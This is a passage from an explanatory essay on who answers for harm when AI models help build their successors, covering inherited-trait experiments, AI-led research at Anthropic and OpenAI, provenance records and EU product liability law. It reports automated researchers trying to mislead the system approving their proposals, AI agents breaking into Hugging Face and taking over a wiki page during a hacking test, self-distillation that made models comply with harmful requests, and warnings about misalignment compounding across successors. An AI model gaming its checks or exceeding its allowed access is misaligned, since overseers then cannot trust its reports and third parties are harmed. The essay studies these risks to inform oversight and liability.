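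Vo's team also examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes when it processes a prompt. Preferring owls had shifted the teachers' activations in a consistent direction. In one of the later layers, the tenth generation still showed 57.5 per cent of its teachers' shift. When the researchers removed the default system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the same direction on every prompt.

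To test whether this leaning affected the model's answers, the researchers measured how a tenth-generation model's activations differed from the original model's, and added that difference to the original model's activations as it wrote. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, even without the system prompt. When the researchers repeated the procedure using a model from a lineage that had never had the trait, the original model never mentioned owls.

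A company could therefore test a model honestly, find nothing wrong, and sell it to a hospital whose system prompt triggers the trait. Running the tests under several system prompts, including the one used in training, would reduce that risk. Measuring activations is less useful before any harm occurs, because it requires the original teachers and so works only for someone who already suspects a particular trait. It would be more useful after a harm, when investigators could compare a late model with the one they suspect. The originators might then learn that their model had influenced Model 4, even though they could not have predicted it.

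The conditions in these lineages favoured inheritance. Vo's team chose two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter. All eight teachers in the study mentioned owls every time, but the share of their answers that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In another lineage, the teacher mostly answered with words, so few answers were left to train on and the trait died out. The experiment also used low-rank training, tested one harmless preference, and restarted every generation from the same model.

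### Traits that hold steady or grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied traits visible in the training text, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism. Another model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait. When each generation was trained from the original model to imitate its predecessor's answers, most traits faded or stayed level. With enough data, a mystical, gushing style lasted for 20 generations without getting stronger.

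Traits rarely grew in these conditions, and their growth was hard to predict. When the models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met the researchers' definition of growth, a rise of at least 15 points out of 100. In one set of runs where models learned from answers to questions, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it, but almost disappeared within six generations when it had trained on 26. When traits grew in these two settings, the writing usually became incoherent, and in one case it turned into strings of lucky emojis.

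Traits grew much more reliably when the researchers kept training the same weights across rounds and rewarded the model for sounding like its latest version and unlike the original. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. A company that keeps updating one model in this way can foresee the danger and has a practical way to limit it. In the other settings, the originators could reasonably expect a trait to persist or fade, but could not have known that two extra examples would determine which.

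Repeated training can also produce a flaw that the first model didn't have. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave a model 20 harmful requests, all of which it refused or answered safely. They trained it to respond as it would have if someone had added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent". The updated model then served as the teacher for the next round.

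In one version of the experiment, Qwen3 14B's rate of complying with a separate set of 440 harmful requests rose from 31 to 97 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-4 14B went from 26 to 94 per cent. The added remark "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise. The researchers reported figures from the point in training when each model's misbehaviour peaked. Harmless requests picked at random did not cause the problem, though specially selected ones did.

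The rounds were small updates to one model, not a lineage of separate systems, but they still make responsibility hard to trace. An investigator who went back to the first model would find that it refused these requests, and nobody had written a bad rule. That leaves the decision to repeat the procedure. Reading the early training material would have reassured people, since it consisted of refusals and a compliment, but testing the model between rounds would have revealed the change while they could still stop.

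### Correcting a successor

An AI system that builds other models may be able to remove faults as well as pass them on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI systems the job of correcting ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and claims that a source doesn't support. For each kind, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. The copies worked for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results and their own scores on several public tests.

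The automated researchers reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test that the researchers had kept hidden. The methods they selected using that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic says the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated figure is the best of many attempts.

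In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result scored 65 per cent on a simulated behavioural test and needed only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released scored close to that, at 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 could make progress using only test scores, whereas the formal builders described earlier needed a proof before they could trust a more capable successor.

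This is evidence that an inherited fault need not be permanent, which bears on the control condition. If Model 2 had been as capable as these systems, and somebody had told it to look for dosing errors, it might have removed the preference before building Model 3. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, so a company could hardly claim that looking for known faults was too expensive.

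The knowledge condition is harder to meet this way because people had already named each kind of misbehaviour and chosen tests for it. When Chen and colleagues let the automated researchers work towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In the hospital case, nobody had a test of whether a model asks for a child's weight, so an automated researcher would have had no test result to improve. Much of the responsibility would then rest with whoever decided what to test.

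The correcting system can introduce problems of its own. AI reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the system resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved proposals. None of the 39 became a method that the paper recommends. A company that relied on such a system would still need somebody to check the system's work.

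The experiment covers only one step, because the corrected models did not build successors. The researchers also did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Both questions matter because the owl lineages suggest that a model can stop showing a trait while traces of it remain inside. Vo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on. If it can, staff might correct Model 2, confirm with careful tests that the fault has gone, and still see it return in Model 4.

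## What developers report about models that help build models

The experiments on inheritance mostly used small models and lineages that researchers set up for the purpose. At the largest developers, models now do a good deal of the work on their successors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much. These figures help in judging how closely the company in the hospital case resembles a real one.

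### How much of the work models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known figure. In May 2026, Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers this estimate conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when including scripts and experimental code.

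Code is only part of what makes a model. A bug in the training code can affect a successor, but the harm in the hospital case came from a grading rule. The 80 per cent figure doesn't show who decides what Claude's successors learn to prefer.

In September 2026, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Claude leads at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or AL4. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem,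 decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly announced that month that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. It expects research to speed up less than its usage figures might suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

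The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Indian Express' summary of the 11-week investigation, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI, but mainly to people using models as research assistants, and human researchers remain in control. It sees signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon".

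Three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 account for much of the acceleration. If staff used each of them to help make the next, as seems likely, a generation now lasts only a month or two. The people who started such a lineage would probably still work at the company when the fourth model went on sale. They could not claim, as Vargas's Jeff might, that the harm was too many years away to think about.

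Whether these models form a lineage depends on how much work counts as substantial. If writing most of the code is enough, several versions of Claude probably qualify. But the models in the hospital case also wrote the rules that determined what their successors would value, and no person read those rules. Neither company reports letting its models decide their successors' values without human review.

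### How far outsiders can check the figures

Almost all public evidence about automated AI research depends on what companies volunteer, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures patchy. The companies also use models for some of the measuring. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. Separately, one copy of Claude judged whether other copies had succeeded at programming tasks, and OpenAI used an AI classifier for much the same purpose. If these models overrate work like their own, the published figures are too high.

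Even an accurate count can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did, so this outside estimate of Claude's effect relied partly on Claude.

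METR saw far more than the public can, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argues that they are justified because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

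METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

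These disagreements matter for the knowledge condition. A company sets a warning threshold so that its staff know when to take more care. If the company doesn't notice that its models have crossed the threshold, people may approve the next training run honestly believing that the old precautions are enough. They would have a reasonable excuse, but whoever was responsible for measuring the threshold might not.

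### Where people still decide

Both companies say that people choose the goals. Anthropic says that in engineering, people supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". This also describes the hospital case, where the originators asked for a grading rule and Model 1 decided what to put in it. A person can choose every goal in a lineage without knowing how the models pursue it.

Who decides what counts as success matters more. When Anthropic set automated alignment researchers to work on an open problem earlier in 2026, its human researchers chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed all the experiments. The hospital company had its models decide what counted as success.

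Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over more research decisions. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. But on a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. A company that let Claude choose every next step would therefore lose many good human decisions along with the bad ones.

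For training runs and releases, OpenAI says that people decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Anthropic found that none of its measured work is at AL5, which implies that people are also still involved before deployment there. Neither account describes what these people read before they decide. The hospital company's staff approved every run, so the company could truthfully have said the same thing as OpenAI.

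Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI systems could become able to design, build and train their successors by themselves, so that each version of Claude could come from the one before it "without human involvement". The company says this is not inevitable.

### Whether human review can keep up

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which somebody else should review before it takes effect. If AI doubles the number of pull requests and the same people spend the same number of hours reviewing them, each change gets half as much review time on average.

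Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Anthropic's engineers now make about five times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) as they did six months earlier. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Those agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

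The waiting suggests that people are still involved, since the agents stop for instructions and approvals. It also puts pressure on the person they are waiting for. Someone with several idle agents can restart them all by approving their work without reading it closely, and nothing will look wrong until a fault appears.

Automated checks do some of the review work. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer clearly improves on human review alone, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

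A model may also miss faults it shares with the model whose work it reviews. If Model 2 had reviewed Model 1's rule, it might have approved the rule because it had also learned to prefer definite doses. The review could then have made matters worse by giving staff a reason to think that someone had checked the rule. People have less reason to look for a fault when they expect another check to catch it, as Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame illustrates.

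The same problem affects the monitoring of agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked a little over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

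People can't reasonably be expected to read all 100,000 transcripts, and having them read only the worst 50 may be a good use of their time. But they then see only what the automated systems flag as serious. That probably would not include a grading rule that favours confident answers, because such a rule does not look like an attack or an attempt to escape. A grading rule takes an afternoon to read, and a company has far fewer rules than transcripts. A person could read every rule if the company kept them separate from its ordinary code.

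Overwork partly excuses an individual reviewer. Someone who has to approve twice as many changes in a day can't be expected to find every fault, but the managers who set that pace know how much time it leaves for each review. Much of the blame for a missed fault may therefore pass from the reviewer to the managers, as in the hospital case it passes from the last approver to whoever left the grading rule out of the summary.

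The supply of capable reviewers may also shrink. NDTV reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since early 2025, although total technical hiring has grown. Engineers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it. If few people now start that way, a company could later still have the right to review its models' work but too few people who can do it well.

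### Warnings about faults that compound

Anthropic describes two ways a fully automated lineage could develop. The models might be well enough aligned, meaning they share their developers' aims, and skilled enough at research to find safety methods that people have missed. They might even decide to stop. Alternatively, the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may not be able to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

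The company gives no measurements for either possibility. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits seldom grew unless the researchers kept training the same weights. A developer that takes its own warning seriously would therefore need to know whether it also keeps training the same weights.

A company that has publicly warned that faults can compound through successors can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen an inherited fault, even if it did not foresee that particular one.

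OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with models that remain aligned. In September 2026 it proposed that frontier training runs continue only if they have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Aircraft and nuclear plants have long needed something similar, and the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to proceed.

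In the hospital example, a safety case would have required someone to explain why the company trusted the grading rule. That explanation would be hard to write without reading the rule, so the requirement could have made up for what the approval summary left out. But Model 3 could also have drafted the safety case for Model 4. The staff would then have had a longer, more persuasive summary to approve, but might have been no better informed.

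A safety case for each run might also miss what happens between runs. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for the kind of training it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that had to stop training one model could similarly move its agents to another branch of the lineage, and a fault shared by both branches would continue to spread.

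### Who answered for what agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and a few days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. As their developer, OpenAI had to explain the agents' conduct. It published an account of what had happened, paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, and tightened the controls on its research systems.

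Fortune (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI failed to disclose it. The company was as answerable for these agents as for the others, but nobody could ask it for an explanation until the evidence came out some other way.

As far as anyone has reported, neither incident came from a fault that one builder passed to another. They were also simpler than the hospital case because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so no separate operator could share the responsibility or be blamed instead. Still, they suggest that it is easy in practice to decide who answers for agents once people know whose they are, even when nobody ordered what the agents did. The pause is also relevant to the control condition, because OpenAI was able to stop the training and did so once it knew what had gone wrong.

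### Measuring contributions from a record

A provenance record describes where something came from and what happened to it. For Model 4, it might list the models that wrote its training text and grading rule, the people who approved the run, and the information each of them had. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that such records are the only workable basis for assigning responsibility when harm arises from many components that each passed their own safety checks. Their proposal concerns AI agents that use tools and work with other agents, so it needs some adjustment to apply to models that build models.

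Hu and colleagues want a record to make each party's causal contribution measurable. They define it as

κ = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | what would have happened without this party's decisions).

Suppose Model 4 had a 0.9 chance of causing an overdose in its first year at the hospital, but would have had a 0.1 chance if the originators had corrected Model 1's rule. The originators' contribution is then 0.8. If each of the three approvers could have reduced the risk by the same amount, each also has a contribution of 0.8.

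A contribution counts towards responsibility only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge this by what a well-informed person in the same role should have anticipated, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by keeping poor records. An approver would not be excused because the summary left out the grading rule if a reasonable approver would have asked about it.

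Each party's responsibility is then proportional to its contribution, and the shares must add up to 1. In the example, the four contributions total 3.2, so they must be scaled down, and nobody can receive more than 1/4. If the company adds a generation with another equally careless approver, the largest possible share falls to 1/5. This dilution may suit a compensation payment, but as a measure of blame the method has the same weakness as the Shapley value, because the originators' share shrinks when somebody else is careless years later.

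The dilution depends on how the record divides people into parties. Hu and colleagues assign every component to whoever developed, deployed or maintained it. If the record lists the company as a single party, the company is responsible for all four models, and its share need not fall as it adds generations. But if the record lists the originators and each approver separately, their shares fall with every new approver. Whoever designs the record makes this choice, possibly long before any harm occurs.

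Any responsibility not assigned to individual parties goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and failed to. The formula does not determine how much the institutions should bear, so people would have to settle that by argument. Giving 1/4 to each of the four parties satisfies the conditions, and so does giving 1/8 to each and leaving half for the institutions.

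The measure also fails when several faults are each enough to cause the harm. If Models 1, 2 and 3 had each added a separate fault that was enough to cause the overdoses, correcting any one would have changed nothing, so the contribution of whoever was responsible for each fault would be 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each builder 1/3. Hu and colleagues' measure would leave all the responsibility with institutions, unless the company was recorded as one party, so that all three faults were removed together.

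### What the preliminary tests measured

Hu and colleagues call the causal contribution a theoretical anchor, because nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise. They suggest estimating it from logs, by replaying events with one decision changed, or by removing components one at a time. Replaying a flight-booking agent's decision might take minutes, but replaying the originators' decision would mean correcting Model 1's rule and then retraining Models 2, 3 and 4, which few companies would want to pay for.

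Their experiments tested only whether monitors could watch an agent at work and estimate the risk that its task was about to fail. The agents worked on four sets of test tasks, including web browsing and customer service. The trained monitors did substantially better than chance and better than a language model without special training. Some also sorted behaviour into categories that a person can inspect. In the web tasks, for instance, a badly aimed search query was a warning sign with a risk score of 0.510, and it typically appeared about a quarter of the way through the task.

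This shows that an agent's record can contain early signs of trouble, which would help somebody step in, but it doesn't show who caused the trouble. A monitor estimates how likely failure is given what has happened so far, which resembles the first term of the formula. The tests did not examine the second term, the risk without a particular party's decisions. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search query to a developer who failed to set limits on searching, but that is their own interpretation of the record. The tests measured whether tasks failed, and an agent can succeed at its task while harming someone. None of the tests involved a model that had built another.

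Even a complete and accurate record can mislead. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) points out that a system may state one rule for when two records refer to the same thing while its software consistently applies another. Every entry can still be correct and consistent with the others.

In a lineage, this could hide a repeated fault. Suppose the company's policy treats two grading rules as the same if they have the same content, but its software gives a rule a new identifier whenever a model rewrites it. Models 1, 2 and 3 word the preference for definite doses slightly differently. After the overdoses, an engineer searches for every model trained under the faulty rule and finds only Model 2. Case proposes an audit that would catch this by looking for pairs of records that the policy treats as the same but the software treats as different. The opposite error, in which one part of the system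 treats two different rules as the same, would not alone fail the audit, though it could let an unread rule through because a different rule was approved earlier.

### What a record can restore

In the hospital case, the grading rule was on file all along, and the investigators used it to trace the fault through three models. By then it could only show where control had been lost. To give anyone more control, it would have had to reach someone with the authority to stop a training run, before the run began and in a form they could use. Hu and colleagues recognise this, and want records produced continuously so that people can intervene in time.

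Records also shift blame towards the people who could have read them. Because the rule was on file, the approvers cannot say they had no way of knowing what it said. If the company had kept no files, the approvers would have had a better excuse, and more of the blame would have fallen on whoever decided not to keep them. Staff may therefore have a reason to prefer that certain things go unrecorded.

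A good record improves answerability the most, because it lets the company tell the families which rule caused the harm, which model wrote it, and who approved its use without reading it. The company still cannot give them a person's reason for preferring definite doses, but it can explain why nobody checked, which may matter more to the families.

When a fault passes invisibly from one model to the next, as in the experiments with owls and numbers, the most useful entries would record which model wrote each batch of training text and which weights the successor started from. Investigators could then tell which model to leave out when they retrain Model 4.

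All of this assumes that somebody outside the company can see the record. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. They could confirm that a grading rule exists and that a person has read it, even if the company had good reasons not to publish the rule. The families could then rely on the evaluators' word as well as the company's, which is an improvement as long as the evaluators are free to report what they find.

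## How law treats a product changed by successive makers

Outside evaluators could confirm that nobody read the grading rule, but the families would need a legal claim to get compensation. Products often pass through several makers before they hurt anyone, so courts and legislators have long had to decide which maker pays. The answer usually depends less on the number of makers than on whether the claim requires fault and who controlled the product when it became dangerous.

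### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, the families would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the overdoses. Nobody has to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would expect. The families would have a fairly good claim against the company, whose staff approved three training runs without reading the rule. A claim based only on the decision to let Model 1 write the rule would be harder to win, because the originators could say they had no reason to think of hospitals.

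Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that under strict liability a claimant has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, not carelessness.

Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* cites an influential American judicial opinion, written by Justice Traynor in 1944. Traynor thought a manufacturer should be liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspection, and a defect then injures someone. This fits Model 4 well, because the hospital could not inspect a rule written three generations earlier.

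American strict liability still depends partly on foresight. If one item departs from its intended design, the manufacturer can be liable even if it took all possible care. But every copy of Model 4 has the same preference for definite doses, so the families would probably have to argue that the design was defective. They would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A rule that rewarded asking for a child's weight is an obvious alternative, and anyone selling a prescribing tool to a hospital can foresee that some patients will be children. The originators' ignorance of hospitals when they built Model 1 would not help the company.

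Shrestha thinks the existing rules suit "automated" AI, which performs tasks that people coded in advance, but not "autonomous" AI, which learns and acts on its own judgement. For autonomous AI, a court would first ask whether the AI's own judgement caused the harm. If so, it would weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on that judgement, and it could hold both liable, or neither. The company clearly had more influence than the hospital. But if four firms had each built one of the models, the court would also have to compare the manufacturers, and Shrestha's test does not explain how to do that.

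### One company and four models

In the European Union, the families would rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which extends strict liability to software. It defines a manufacturer as any natural or legal person who develops or produces a product, has one designed or manufactured, or puts their own name on it.

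Models 2 and 3 cannot be manufacturers because they are not legal persons. If the company argued that Model 3 had developed Model 4, the company would still be the one that had Model 4 designed and that sold it under its own name. Giving the work to a model therefore does not put another liable party between the company and the families.

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text as it stood shortly before signature, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the articles, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a note telling doctors to check the child's weight might not protect the company. A manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected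 behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This rule conflicts with Matthias's view that it is unfair to hold makers responsible for behaviour they could not predict.

The company could still escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That defence would fail in the hospital case, because anyone could have asked Model 4 about a sick child and seen that it named a dose without asking for a weight. The defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not its origin. Even if the preference had passed invisibly through lists of numbers, the company would have to show that tests of Model 4 could not have revealed it. The company would have a better chance with a trait that appears only under an unusual system prompt.

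The doctors' mistakes would not reduce the company's liability either. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the same amount even if a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce that amount. This differs from Hart and Honoré's view that a later person's free and informed act can relieve an earlier person of responsibility.

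### When another firm makes the change

Suppose the company sells Model 1 to a medical software firm, which retrains it to give prescribing advice and sells the result. Under European Union law, the firm counts as a manufacturer if it made a "substantial modification" outside the company's control. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

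The company can still be liable even though the firm is now a manufacturer. To avoid liability, the company would have to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it sold Model 1, which it could not do if Model 1 already preferred definite doses. The firm could avoid liability by proving that the defect related to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a refurbished car, whose brakes and engine are separate parts, but it is hard to apply to a neural network, because retraining can change all the weights at once and nobody can easily tell which of them hold a preference.

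Both firms could therefore be liable, and the families could claim the full amount from either. If a court awarded €900,000 and the software firm had gone bankrupt, the company would have to pay all of it. If both were solvent, whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. Under this kind of joint liability, each additional liable firm makes the families' claim more secure and may reduce the share that each firm finally pays.

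The families' claim against the company would be weaker if the firm had used Model 1 only as a tool, to write the training text and grading rule for a new model of its own. The maker of a defective component can be liable, even if the component is intangible, but the component must be integrated into the product or connected to it. A grading rule affects a model during training and is not part of the finished model. Under the recitals, information is also not a product. The families could argue instead that Model 1 was a defective product and caused their injuries, as a faulty factory machine might cause a car's brakes to fail. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

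So a single handover between firms might end the originators' liability, even though the company would remain liable for the same fault after three internal handovers. If people released Model 1 as free software outside any commercial activity, they would not be liable under the directive; only a firm that built it into a commercial product would be.

The hospital could become a manufacturer too. If it asked Model 4 to build a successor suited to its patients, it would have developed a product for its own use, which the definition covers.

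### When the modifier is the company's own model

Now suppose Model 4 is already in the hospital and the company's newer Model 5 rewrites it overnight without any employee's approval. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. A product stays within a manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates, so the company would remain liable even if no one knew what Model 5 was doing.

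This is much weaker control than philosophers usually require for blame. The company has it merely because it could have changed Model 4, even if nobody there understood the model well enough to know it needed changing.

The European Union's recitals add that an AI system counts as newly marketed when its continuous learning substantially modifies it. This restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire. At one or two months per generation, ten years covers at least 60 generations. But the period runs separately for each product, so a claim against the seller of Model 1 could expire while a claim against the seller of Model 4 remained open.

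### Getting hold of the grading rule

The families would have to prove the defect and the causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the families have made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that Model 4 was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the families show that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

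German law goes further by letting courts also order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the families had sued only the firm that sold Model 4, the court could still ask the maker of Model 1 for its grading rule. But a third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect because it refused. The families might do better to sue the maker of Model 1 as well. The court could then have an expert examine the rule in a separate procedure that protects trade secrets. At first, only the other parties' lawyers would be allowed to see the evidence.

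These rules also give companies a reason to keep records, because a court can presume a product is defective if it lacks the logging the law requires.

### Which countries have the new rules

The directive covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, as a correction published in May clarified. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules.

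Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 more states under way and 13 reporting no significant progress. The count apparently leaves out Germany's act, published on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

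People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The families' rights could therefore depend on where the hospital is. National versions also differ. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which makes the rule easier for claimants to use.

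The directive does not bind Britain. Britain's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products under British strict liability, but it does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims, such as one for negligence against the hospital. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Such an act could matter for lineages,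 because a grading rule has its effect before there is a product to sell.

### The AI Act and modified models

*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties that companies must meet in advance and leaves liability to other laws. Those other laws decide who compensates the families. The Act can still affect liability, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

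The Act places duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. A firm that modifies another provider's model may become a provider itself, with duties that cover only its modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

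Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to who introduced a fault. A short round of retraining under a bad grading rule might teach a model dangerous behaviour while using far less than a third of the original computing power. Four successive firms could each use 30 per cent of the original amount, 120 per cent in total, without any of them crossing the one-third threshold.

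The threshold applies only to firms that modify other providers' models, so it does not apply when a company uses one of its own models to modify another. Under the guidelines, further work on a model by its provider, or on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the company trains each successor from scratch, as in the hospital case, it is the provider of all four models.

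### Iterative liability

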